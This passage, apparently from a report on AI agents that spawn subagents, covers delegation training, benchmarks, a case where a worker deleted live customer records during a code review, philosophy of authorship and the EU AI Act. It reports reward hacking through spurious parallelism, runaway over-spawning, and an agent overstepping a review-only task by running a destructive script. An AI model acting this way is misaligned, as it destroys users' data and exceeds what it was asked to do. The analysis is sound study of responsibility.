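The performance term measures how well the model solved the task. The parallel term rewards it for creating workers. Without that term, training tended towards what the team calls serial collapse, where the model does everything itself and training doesn't show whether delegation would help. But the parallel term can also lead to what the team calls "spurious parallelism", where the model earns reward by starting many workers without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The finish term counters this by rewarding subtasks that workers complete.

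A model could presumably still collect the finish reward by handing out trivial subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so only the performance term counts by the end.

The team also limits each attempt by its "critical steps", a measure of how long the run takes when workers run side by side. For each stage of a run, it adds the steps taken by the main agent to those taken by the slowest worker:

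critical steps = Σ (main agent's steps + slowest worker's steps)

Suppose the main agent spends one step creating three workers, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps. The stage counts as 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, although the agents took 21 steps altogether. Adding a fourth worker with an eight-step task would leave the count at 11, but splitting the ten-step task evenly between two workers would reduce it to 1 + 6 = 7. The measure therefore rewards the model for dividing the longest task but not for adding workers elsewhere, and it doesn't penalise the extra work they do.

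The team trained the model on tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. None of the training prompts told the model to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. The finished system completed broad searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its score for finding the right items, which penalises both omissions and wrong entries, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

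*Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, describes swarms of up to 100 workers "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". According to product material cited in the survey, the next version, K2.6, raises the maximum to 300. Moonshot has since released a larger successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026).

Moonshot rewarded delegation early in training, supplied tasks that favoured it, and measured time in a way that does not count the extra work, but it did not choose the workers that appear in a customer's run. A developer who connects Kimi K2.5 to a harness gets the habits that training produced, and cannot see them in the harness's settings.

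### How much the composition varies

Gao and colleagues tested how the choice of model affects delegation by having ten models direct workers on 400 problems of eight kinds, including finding the cause of a computer failure and writing a long survey article. All ten used the same framework and drew their workers from the same pool of models. Average accuracy ranged from about 25 for Qwen3-30b-a3b, a small open model, to about 50 for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since overtaken most of the ten, but the comparison still shows how much results can vary when only the directing model changes.

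Kimi K2.5 and the large Qwen3.5 model kept considerably more workers active at once than the others did, but they were not the quickest. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work with a moderate number of workers, which the researchers attribute to better division of the task. The small Qwen model often cost more than the large one and did worse, and the researchers found that weaker directing models often needed more interactions and repeated work. A builder who swaps one model for another can therefore change the composition of every run without changing any limits. The benchmark provides less evidence about the first decision in the table, because the directing models had no tools and were not allowed to solve the problems themselves.

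Over-spawning has appeared in products as well as in training. The runaway loops that Anthropic reported in July are one example, though its release note gives no figure for how often they occurred.

However, creating many tasks is not always a fault. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, tried to rebuild a program called delta. It passed 706 of 949 hidden tests after 10.5 hours and only 714 after 20. The agent had begun generating its own test cases and spent most of its last six hours fixing those, while whole features remained unfinished. In a run with workers, the main agent handed out 36 new tasks by feature over the same range of scores, which kept the workers moving to unfinished parts of the program. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations and do not use them to estimate how often either pattern occurs.

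To judge who designed a particular system, it would be most useful to measure how much its composition changes when the same model receives the same request under the same settings. Neither the comparison between models nor the delta case provides this measurement. There are reasons to expect some variation. Gao and colleagues represent each decision by the directing model as a random draw from possible actions, with probabilities that depend on the state of the run. Anthropic suggests that users compare a workflow's script with the one from a previous run, which would be pointless if Claude always wrote the same script. But a model could vary its prompts a great deal and still create the same two reviewers nearly every time, in which case a builder could predict the composition fairly well. If it instead created two workers in one run and nine in the next, the builder could hardly predict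 the composition at all.

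## Does granting the permission count as deliberately building the agent?

The engineers at the online shop clearly built the root agent on purpose. For part of one morning, that agent belonged to a larger system that also included the two workers under it and the third worker that ran the script. The dispute is over whether the engineers deliberately built that system too, or only the agent that produced it.

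It also isn't obvious whether the larger system is a further agent with abilities of its own or four separate agents that passed text to one another.

### Is the whole tree a further agent?

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research, that a group of agents can have capacities its members lack. They define a system as having agency if it acts on information from its surroundings in pursuit of an objective, has some model of how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. Agency comes in degrees. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it reacts to the temperature without modeling outcomes or adapting. A self-driving car meets all three conditions to some extent.

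A group can score highly even if its members do not. The researchers draw partly on psychology, where people can correct one another's judgement by comparing how confident they are. Agents that share estimates of their uncertainty might likewise catch errors that each would miss alone. The researchers say these effects are possible but not automatic, and they report no experiments of their own. They argue that people who focus on individual models will underestimate what systems of agents can do and what can go wrong with them.

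Their argument about subgoals is the most relevant to spawning. An agent that works out how to reach a given goal has what they call solution autonomy. Once one agent sets a goal for another, the pair also has a degree of goal autonomy, and as the chain grows, the user's original request constrains each new goal less. In the database case, for example, the user asked for a review of a change, the root agent asked for a search for logic errors, and the logic worker asked for the verification of one finding. Each request was a reasonable part of the one before it. But a review normally changes nothing, and the wording of the third request no longer implied that.

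The term "goal autonomy" is too strong here, though. The agents in the tree gained more freedom to choose means, but every goal in the chain still served the review that the user wanted, and no agent chose an end of its own.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses a finer scale, describing agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the surroundings and oneself, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. It allows that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. By this measure the tree could plan and decide, and it could hold more text than the root agent alone because each worker had its own context window. But the worker that found the test script had not seen the user's request, and the root agent had seen the request but not the script. The worker's report matched what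 the logic worker expected, so nothing alerted any agent in the tree that something had gone wrong. A group can therefore have faults, as well as capacities, that its members lack, since a single agent that had seen all of this might have hesitated.

Miehling and colleagues reserve the word "tool" for things that have no agency and that an agent must call with well-defined parameters. An instruction like "Verify this finding" leaves too much open to fit that description, so on their definition we can't avoid talk of a further agent by calling the workers the root agent's tools.

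Philosophers have no agreed rule for when parts make up a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, some even deny that a baker who makes a cookie creates a new object. On accounts on which agency is graded, the tree was an agent to a modest degree while the run lasted. Who designed it doesn't depend on whether it was an agent, since people design many systems that are not agents, such as assembly lines.

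### The argument that the builder designed the tree

The case for treating the engineers as the designers of the whole tree has four premises:

1. The engineers knowingly chose a system that staffs itself.
2. They fixed the range of workers it could create, through the depth limit, the tools and what the machine could reach.
3. They could have withheld the permission, and then no worker would have existed.
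4. Someone who knowingly starts a process that makes things, fixes its range and could have prevented it has deliberately made whatever it makes.

It follows that the engineers deliberately built the tree, including the worker that nobody had in mind.

The premises about the engineers' actions are true in the database case, but not for every builder. A builder who keeps a vendor's defaults may get nested workers without choosing them, as Claude Code's users did in June 2026. The power to prevent something also proves little by itself, since the electricity company could have cut off the shop's supply but did not design the tree.

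Most of the dispute therefore concerns the general principle that links starting a process to making its products. An example in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives this principle some support. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the method is random and has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result.

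But the coin example concerns who is responsible for an outcome, and a person can be responsible for one without having designed it. A coin also selects between two options that the person has already identified, whereas the engineers never identified "a worker that runs the removal script" as an option. Nobody could have listed every worker the permission allowed.

### The argument that the model designed it at runtime

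The opposing argument starts from what designing involves:

1. To design a thing, one must have a plan of that thing.
2. No person had a plan of this tree.
3. The model produced one.

On this argument, the model designed the tree and the engineers did not.

The theory behind the first premise comes from *Artifact* (1999), an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. *Artifact* defines an artifact as an object that someone intentionally made for a purpose, and says that every artifact has an author. Following the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, it adds that the object's existence and some of its properties must depend on the author's intention to make something of a certain kind. In complex projects, authors often express that intention in drawings, parts lists and instructions, and a workflow script that Claude writes is close to such a document.

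The database case had no such script. The root agent planned two workers, and the logic worker later planned a third. No person or model wrote a description of all four agents before they existed. If designing the tree requires a plan of the whole tree, then no person or model designed it.

The requirement is also stricter than the theory behind it. Hilpinen's condition requires only some of an object's properties to depend on its author's intention, because a finished object always has more properties than its author had in mind. A carpenter who makes a table, for example, does not plan the grain of the wood. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry even allows that a person can make an artifact while experimenting with materials, without intending any particular type of object. The engineers did have a partial plan, for a review system with up to two layers of workers that could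 use a shell.

There may be no sharp line between enough of a plan and too little, because authorship comes in degrees. The entry illustrates this with the thirteenth-century philosopher Bonaventure's four ways of making a book. A scribe copies a text, a compiler combines other people's texts, a commentator adds explanations to them, and an author writes mainly new material. The engineers' share in the third worker is hard to place on this scale. They may have written most of the words in its context, through standing instructions and tool descriptions. The model wrote only a short delegation prompt, but that prompt determined what the worker set out to do.

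The argument for the model faces a further difficulty if models have no intentions. The tree would then have no author except the people involved, and whatever they did not intend would be a by-product, like a tailor's scraps of cloth. The line between by-products and artifacts is unclear. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a path that people wear between a kitchen and a vegetable garden by walking. On the standard definition it is not an artifact, although an identical path made on purpose would be. The worn path might become an artifact if the owner noticed and approved of it, or perhaps only if the owner began to sweep it. A user who reads a workflow script, saves it and runs it again has done something similar with the model's plan. In the database case, nobody had a chance to adopt the tree, because it was gone by the time anyone learned of the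 deletion.

### A founder and the teams formed later

Suppose a woman founds a company and gives her managers the power to hire. Nine years later, a manager in another city forms a team of four, and the team loses a client's files. The founder chose to delegate hiring, set the budgets, and could have kept all hiring to herself. She meets every condition in the argument for the builder, but hardly anyone would say she designed that team.

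Delegating a choice is itself a choice, as a defender of the argument can reply, and the founder is responsible for it. She chose which managers to trust, what powers to give them and how to check their work. If she let every new team handle clients' only copies of their files, the loss is partly her fault. But choosing who will decide is different from making the decision, so the fact that she delegated is no reason to think she designed the team.

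The comparison fails in one important respect. The company can dismiss the manager and the client may be able to sue, so responsibility the founder doesn't bear can fall on another person, whereas the logic worker cannot bear any. Builders also have closer control than founders. They can take a tool away from every future worker by editing a file, and they can require a person's approval before risky actions. These differences are good reasons to hold builders to a stricter standard of responsibility for the tree, but they don't show that the builder designed it.

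### Intention, plans and foresight in two systems

A second system helps separate designing an agent from being responsible for what it does. Suppose the same engineers had left the spawning permission off and written a fixed pipeline, a program that follows the same steps every time. It would start a security reviewer and a logic reviewer, then a verifier. The engineers would have written the verifier's prompt in advance, with instructions to confirm each finding by running the matching test script. On the same machine, this verifier would run the same script and delete the same records.

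The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith. In Donald Davidson's example, a person flips a switch, lights up a room and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action that is intentional under only some of its descriptions. In the pipeline, the engineers intentionally create a verifier that runs test scripts. In the database case, they intentionally let an agent create helpers, but they do not intentionally create a worker that runs test scripts. They don't intentionally delete records in either case.

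Davidson also held that people do more than they intend. The person in his example did alert the burglar, because flipping the switch was intentional under at least one description. A defender of the builder could likewise say that the engineers created the third worker without meaning to. But the model's choices came between the engineers' setting and that worker. If those had been another person's free choices, we would usually attribute the worker to that person. The two sides disagree about whether a model's choices have the same effect, and Davidson's account does not settle the question.

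The two systems differ more clearly in what the engineers planned. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, characterise artifacts by their place in "use plans", roughly, plans for achieving a goal with the object. The engineers had such a plan for every worker in the pipeline. In the database case, they planned to request a review from the root agent and read its answer. Only the logic worker's output contained a plan for using the verifier.

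The two systems differ much less in what their builders could foresee. The engineers in the database case could have predicted the range of things a worker might do, though not this exact worker. A worker with a shell can run any program that the machine's permissions allow. The pipeline's builders knew that test scripts would run, while the engineers in the database case had to allow for the possibility. Either group could have asked what would happen if a test script used the live database.

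### Continuing control and the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people can have so little foresight and control over a machine that nobody is responsible for what it does. One of his examples is an elevator system that learns from the traffic in its building. An executive waits half an hour for an elevator and misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias held that people can justly be held responsible only for what they can sufficiently control. He concluded that nobody was responsible for the delay, since nobody had that control over the elevator.

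Matthias described a gradual change in the programmer's role "from coder to creator of software organisms". A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. With a neural network, the programmer has to test the network to infer what it has learned. In genetic programming, where a program evolves other programs, code written by a machine comes between the programmer and the product.

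The database case fits only part of this account. The model did not learn during the run the way the elevator did, because its training had ended. Genetic programming is a closer parallel, since a machine wrote the delegation prompt that came between the engineers and the result. Matthias also observed that a software agent may act where its creator cannot see it, so the creator learns of a fault too late to step in, as happened to the engineers when the script ran.

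The gap is narrower than it seems, however. In a note, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. His argument therefore concerns the machine's specific behaviour, not the earlier decision to put it into use. The engineers could be responsible for giving the worker a shell on a machine connected to live data even if they are not responsible for its choice of script. Matthias also thought that society could not do without learning machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as planetary exploration, but a shop can review its code without giving workers access to its customer records.

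Matthias gives statistical foresight little weight. He argues that even if 97% of elevators perform almost perfectly, that figure doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. This seems too strict. A builder who knows that one run in a thousand will execute a destructive script knows enough to disconnect the database, even without knowing which run it will be.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a different standard for control, which they developed for autonomous weapons but meant to apply more widely. It has two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. It does not require a person to operate the system directly or be nearby when it acts.

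The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We can test this by asking how the system would have behaved if the facts had been different. The paper's example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The worker in the database case had a similar fault. It ran the script on the live database just as it would have on a practice copy, so its behaviour did not depend on the difference that mattered most.

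The fixed pipeline fails this test in the same way. A system that creates its own workers could do better, because a model that detected the live connection could create a worker to test the finding on a copy. The pipeline can do this only if its engineers included that step.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Philosophers often explain tracing with a driver who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes. The driver is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink, but nobody would say that the driver designed the crash. The shop's engineers were probably in the required position, since they could have found out what the shell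 could reach.

Tracing would fail if the people who understood the system were not the people accountable for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same split could arise between a model maker and a shop. The model maker knows how readily its model delegates but has never heard of the shop, while the shop knows it will have to answer to its customers but may not know how the model delegates.

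The paper also says that users have a duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex the system of people and machines, the harder it is to establish afterwards who was responsible. OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents in its beta feature, which makes it harder both to check the system beforehand and to establish responsibility afterwards.

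| Criterion | Database case | Fixed pipeline |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Intention under a description | The engineers intended to allow workers, but not to create this one | They intended to create this verifier, but not to delete records |
| Possession of a plan | No person had a plan for the verifier | The engineers had a plan for every worker |
| Foresight of the range | They could foresee that a worker might run a script that reached live data | They could foresee the same, and knew that test scripts would run |
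| Control: tracking | Fails | Fails |
| Control: tracing | Probably holds | Probably holds |

The engineers intended and planned the pipeline's verifier but not the worker in the database case, so by those two tests they designed only the verifier. The tests of foresight and tracing give nearly the same result for both systems, because the engineers could have discovered the danger in either one. People who take "deliberately building" to mean intending and planning will therefore deny that the engineers built the whole tree, while people who take it to mean knowingly running an avoidable risk will say that they did. The engineers' foresight is a strong reason to hold them responsible for the deletion, but it does not show that they designed the worker that carried it out.

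### A type from the builder, an instance from the model

An intermediate position divides the design work between the engineers and the model. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that an artifact can be a type with many instances. The inventor of a kind of paper clip is the author of the type, and each clip in a box is an instance. Similarly, the engineers designed a type of system, a code reviewer with up to two layers of workers and certain tools, and the model composed one instance of it that morning.

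This accounts for much of what is plausible in both arguments. Every tree that the shop's agent could create on that machine could reach the live database, and that feature came from the engineers. The model decided to verify the finding and wrote a prompt without a warning, but those features belonged to one run. The theory also allows an artifact to have several authors, so the model maker can share authorship of the type because it trained the model's habits of delegation.

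The main weakness is that this type determines so little about its instances. A paper clip's design determines nearly everything that matters about a clip, and the machine that bends the wire adds nothing to the design. The engineers' design, by contrast, left the number of workers, their tasks and their prompts to the model. Juvshik, in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, points out that someone who tries to make a chair and fails may still have made a piece of furniture, and that broader intentions are easier to fulfil. We can just as easily say that the builder designed the type if the type is "agents that do things with a shell". But the broader the description, the less we can learn from it about who designed the worker that ran the script.

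The position also doesn't determine which description of the type to use, and two descriptions fit what the engineers did. If the type was "a system that reviews code without changing anything", the tree that deleted the records was a failed instance, and the fault seems to lie in how the model composed it. But the tree was a good instance of "a system that creates whatever workers it needs, with access to a shell", and under that description the fault seems to lie in the design.

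Users may also affect what type of thing an artifact is. Juvshik borrows Marcel Scheele's example of the figure-eight, a metal device that manufacturers designed for descending a rope. Many climbers also began using it to secure their partners, and on Scheele's account this use made it a device for that purpose too. If the shop's staff had come to rely on their reviewer to repair data, its type might have changed without any decision by the engineers who built it.

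One can repair the position by defining the type narrowly, as the tools, credentials, standing instructions and limits that the builder fixed for every possible tree. We can then judge the type using the older encyclopedia entry's distinction between how well an object matches what its author intended and how well the intended object suits its purpose. The tree matched the engineers' settings, with two layers and only permitted tools. But a tree with those settings was unsuitable for reviewing code on a machine that used live data, whatever prompts the model wrote. The repaired position identifies the engineers' contribution to the harm, though it leaves the task and the arrangement of the workers outside the type.

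### Can a model be an author without being responsible?

Authors are not always responsible for what they make. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a pipe. The entry treats the hook as a simple artifact, which makes Betty its author. Nobody would hold her morally responsible if the hook later injured someone.

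Responsibility requires more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a responsible person's way of deciding must respond to reasons and be their own. It is their own only if they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them, and have good evidence for both beliefs. A language model can respond to reasons to some extent; the worker might well have left the script alone if the delegation prompt had included a warning about live records. But there is much less basis for saying that the worker had taken responsibility for how it made decisions.

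A model could therefore be the author of a composition without being responsible for it, if authorship requires only the goal-directed behaviour that Betty showed. If authorship requires conscious intention, there is little reason to think that current models qualify, and the argument for runtime authorship fails. Neither case excuses the engineers, whose responsibility for leaving the database within reach depends on what they knew or could have found out, even if the model wrote every prompt.

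Chai and Railton argue that the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does corporations, without treating the agents as people, provided that the agents can pursue goals, follow or break norms, and respond to benefits and harms. Corporations have no unified mind, yet the authorities can fine them, withdraw their certification or break them up. This works partly because corporations own property and continue to exist after the offence. The third worker owned nothing, and its work was over once it had reported to the logic worker. Retraining or withdrawing the underlying model would be the nearest equivalent to a penalty, and the model maker would bear the cost.

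## How do EU rules based on intended purpose apply?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties without first settling who designed a system. It is a product-safety law that follows the pattern of the EU's rules for machinery and medical devices. A company that puts an AI system on the market or into use must meet requirements whose strictness depends mainly on the purpose the company has stated for the system. This approach is hard to apply to an agent that creates its own workers, because the company states the purpose before any of the workers exist.

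### Who can be a provider

Article 3 of the Act defines two main roles, provider and deployer. A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The online shop in the database case therefore had both roles, because its engineers assembled the code reviewer and its staff used it.

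The model had neither role, because only a person or an organisation can be a provider. The duties would also make no sense for a model, since the provider of a high-risk system has to keep technical documentation, sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and answer to market surveillance authorities. Even if the logic worker was the author of the third worker, as Betty the crow was the author of her hook, the Act has no role for that kind of author and treats whatever the model composes as the behaviour of a system that someone else provided.

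The Act does regulate the model as a product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are both regulated. The model maker has duties for the model, such as supplying technical documentation and a summary of the training data, and the builder has duties for the system. The builder of a high-risk system also has to obtain the model maker's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its risk management. In the database case, the habit of handing verification to a fresh worker came with the model, while the shell and the two layers were part of the system.

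The Act has no separate category for agents. In its help page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model enough to cover them, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in classifying it as a model with systemic risk, which brings its maker further duties.

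### The purpose on paper

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use that the provider's materials specify. The intended purpose therefore depends on what the provider wrote. An engineer's private hopes for the system don't change it, and the model's behavior during a run doesn't change it by itself.

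A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. One high-risk group consists of certain products that already need an outside safety check, such as some medical devices, and the safety components of such products. The other covers listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and security. Before release, they must also put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

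Reviewing an online shop's code is not on the list, so the high-risk duties would not apply to the shop's agent even after December 2027, whatever depth limit the engineers chose. Losing several thousand customers' records would not change the agent's classification, though data protection law would still apply to those records. Nannini and colleagues find a gap in the law for agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. EU cybersecurity rules can cover such software, but they concern attacks and unauthorised access, and no attacker was involved when the third worker deleted the records.

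Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose a software company sells a shop an office agent that can create workers, and a manager asks it to help fill a warehouse job. The agent creates one worker to convert the applications to plain text, a separate worker to score each application, and another to rank the scores. Taken alone, the worker that converts the applications does clerical work, and the Act lets providers exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural task.

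The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it opened for consultation in May, would rule out the exemption here. Where several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as one system, and it would treat agents that coordinate through linked actions the same way. A provider therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the job among workers. Requiring a person to approve each worker would not avoid them either, because human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose.

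For classification, then, the Commission would treat a tree of workers as one system only if their linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", which depends on the provider's documents. The provider has to make this assessment before release, when it can judge the type of system it built but not the particular trees the model will assemble.

### An open-ended permission under the May 2026 draft

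Many agents have no single use. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk. This would apply particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service does not prevent this outcome if the provider's examples or marketing effectively promote them.

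The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that users decide what a multi-purpose system is for, so the user defines the intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties. This argument is strongest where the provider has consistently limited the product's uses and a customer exceeds those limits. It is harder to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. Under the draft, a provider that leaves the uses open has already put a high-risk system on the market, regardless of who later uses it for hiring.

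The draft's general principles do not mention spawning permissions, so how they apply to one has to be inferred. A permission that restricts neither the types of worker nor their tasks makes more uses feasible. With access to the shop's files, the office agent could create one worker to rank job applicants and another to assess a customer's credit, and its seller could foresee both. But the draft's test starts with how the provider presents the system, and feasibility alone does not meet it. If every document about the shop's code reviewer describes it as a code reviewer, it is not a hiring system merely because its workers could read a job application.

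The result changes if the provider advertises the open-ended permission. A product page might promise that the agent will create any specialist a task requires, which invites customers to use it for anything. The technical documentation, which also helps to define the intended purpose, would describe the same permission. A ban on hiring in the terms of service would conflict with both documents. Advertising an open-ended permission without consistent limits therefore probably makes the system high-risk from the day of release, before the model has created any workers.

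Nannini and colleagues describe a similar choice for companies that sell general agent platforms: restrict the intended purpose through both contracts and technical means, or design for the strictest requirements they can foresee. The technical means matter because, as the researchers point out, the model might not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files". A provider that blocks the agent's access to job applications has better evidence that it is serious about excluding them.

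Taken literally, the draft would make many general office agents high-risk. But the Commission also states in the draft that only a limited set of uses is high-risk. The two are hard to reconcile, and the Commission may narrow the passage. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline for comments. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They do not seem to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

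### Does a new worker modify the system?

Under Article 3(23), a change to a high-risk system after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, points out that providers have a strategic choice, because the more broadly they define the initial assessment, the more of the later changes count as planned. For an agent that creates workers, a broad assessment would have to rely on facts that hold for every possible tree of workers, such as which files any worker can reach.

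Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour can change after release. The weights in the table are the numbers inside a model that are set during training.

| Change | Examples | Is it a substantial modification? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anticipated adaptation | Choosing tools from a documented list, using information from the current session, looking up documents | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks |
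| Continued learning | Updating the model's weights from use, or training it further on users' conversations | Possibly, if the provider did not foresee and test it in the assessment |
| Unanticipated drift | New patterns of tool use, memory that builds up across sessions, combinations of tools that reach undocumented uses | The hardest case, because the provider may be unable to tell whether the system is still the one it assessed |

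Suppose the office agent has passed an assessment for ranking outside applicants, and its documentation lists two types of worker, a reader and a scorer. Creating a scorer looks like anticipated adaptation because the documentation lists that type, but the model also writes the scorer's task. If the provider tested scorers only on comparing applications with the job description, a task such as predicting how long an applicant will stay in the job is untested, and the provider may not have foreseen it. The assessment therefore has to cover the range of delegation prompts as well as the types of worker.

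A worker type that the model invents is harder to classify. For example, the model might assign a general-purpose worker to search applicants' social media accounts. This is not continued learning, because the weights stay the same. If the assessment covered general-purpose workers with web access and tasks like this, the provider can say it anticipated the worker. Otherwise, the worker resembles drift, because the model has combined available tools for a use that nobody documented.

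It is also unclear whether a worker that exists for three minutes changes the system or is just something the system did. If the worker runs only once, the more natural view is that the system did something unexpected. If someone saves the worker's definition and the agent uses it every week, it is much harder to deny that the system has changed.

A composition can also move a system from one high-risk use to another. CERRE describes a retailer whose staff reconfigure a tool for screening outside applicants so that it also evaluates employees for promotion. They give it performance and attendance records and add a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

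The office agent's model might make a similar change by creating new workers, without anyone reconfiguring the system. Under Article 3(23), an unplanned change that affects compliance is a substantial modification even if the intended purpose stays the same, and the article does not require that a person make the change. Workers that judge employees from untested data could affect the system's accuracy and the risks it poses, so it would probably not be enough for the provider to argue that the purpose stated in its documents was still the same.

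A system that was not high-risk at the start has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. Suppose an engineer asks the shop's code reviewer why so many faults reach customers, and the model creates a worker for each programmer to score that person's work. Monitoring employees' performance is on the high-risk list, but nobody at the shop asked the system to do it. The nearest rule, in Article 25, applies when someone modifies a system's intended purpose. CERRE concludes that this rule is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The rule fits better if managers start using the scores in appraisals, because the managers have then given the system a new purpose.

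Nannini and colleagues argue that providers cannot tell drift from normal variation between runs without records that let them replay what happened. They recommend regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, monitoring against the original assessment, and a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial.

An April 2026 paper concludes that a provider cannot lawfully market a high-risk agent whose drift it cannot trace. The paper presents this as current law, which was premature because most high-risk duties were not due to start until that August, and the July amendment then postponed them. The argument is stronger as a warning about December 2027, when the postponed duties start to apply. A provider that cannot detect when its agent has left the assessed range will struggle to show that the agent still meets the requirements.

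### A customer who raises the limits

Under Article 25, a deployer or another third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, sets them out:

1. The party puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
2. The party makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
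3. The party modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, in such a way that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a vendor sells a shop a hiring agent that allows one layer of workers by default and up to three if the settings are changed. The shop raises the limit to three. If the vendor's conformity assessment covered all three layers, the vendor planned for the change and remains the provider.

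If the vendor assessed only the default, the answer is less clear. CERRE leaves open a similar case, in which a human resources department uses the vendor's own settings to change how a tool scores applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risks may change even though nobody has altered the code. Offering a setting is some evidence that the vendor foresaw the change, but the vendor may not have assessed the higher values. The shop's position would depend largely on whether the extra layers affect compliance. For example, the shop could become the provider if the logs missed workers in the third layer, or if the staff overseeing the agent could no longer follow how it reached a score.

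Raising the limits on a code reviewer would have no such effect. The reviewer was not high-risk before and its purpose stays the same, so none of the three situations applies. But a customer can become a provider without changing any limit. CERRE gives the example of a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general-purpose system that was not high-risk. It is less sure about a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which some of them then use to compare candidates. If such use is enough to make the company a provider, many ordinary customers could become providers.

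Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. For an agent with permission to spawn workers, these failure modes should presumably include any tendency to create too many workers or to leave warnings out of delegation prompts. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a provider would still have to help under a separate rule for component suppliers.

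According to CERRE, the AI Act does not appear to require a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. A shop could therefore take on a provider's duties by changing a number in a settings file, without the vendor or even the shop noticing. A vendor's update can also move a system away from what its provider assessed, as when Anthropic changed Claude Code's default depth in July. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25 and on substantial modification, both of which CERRE described as forthcoming in June 2026.

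### Can a fixed purpose fit a system that chooses its own route?

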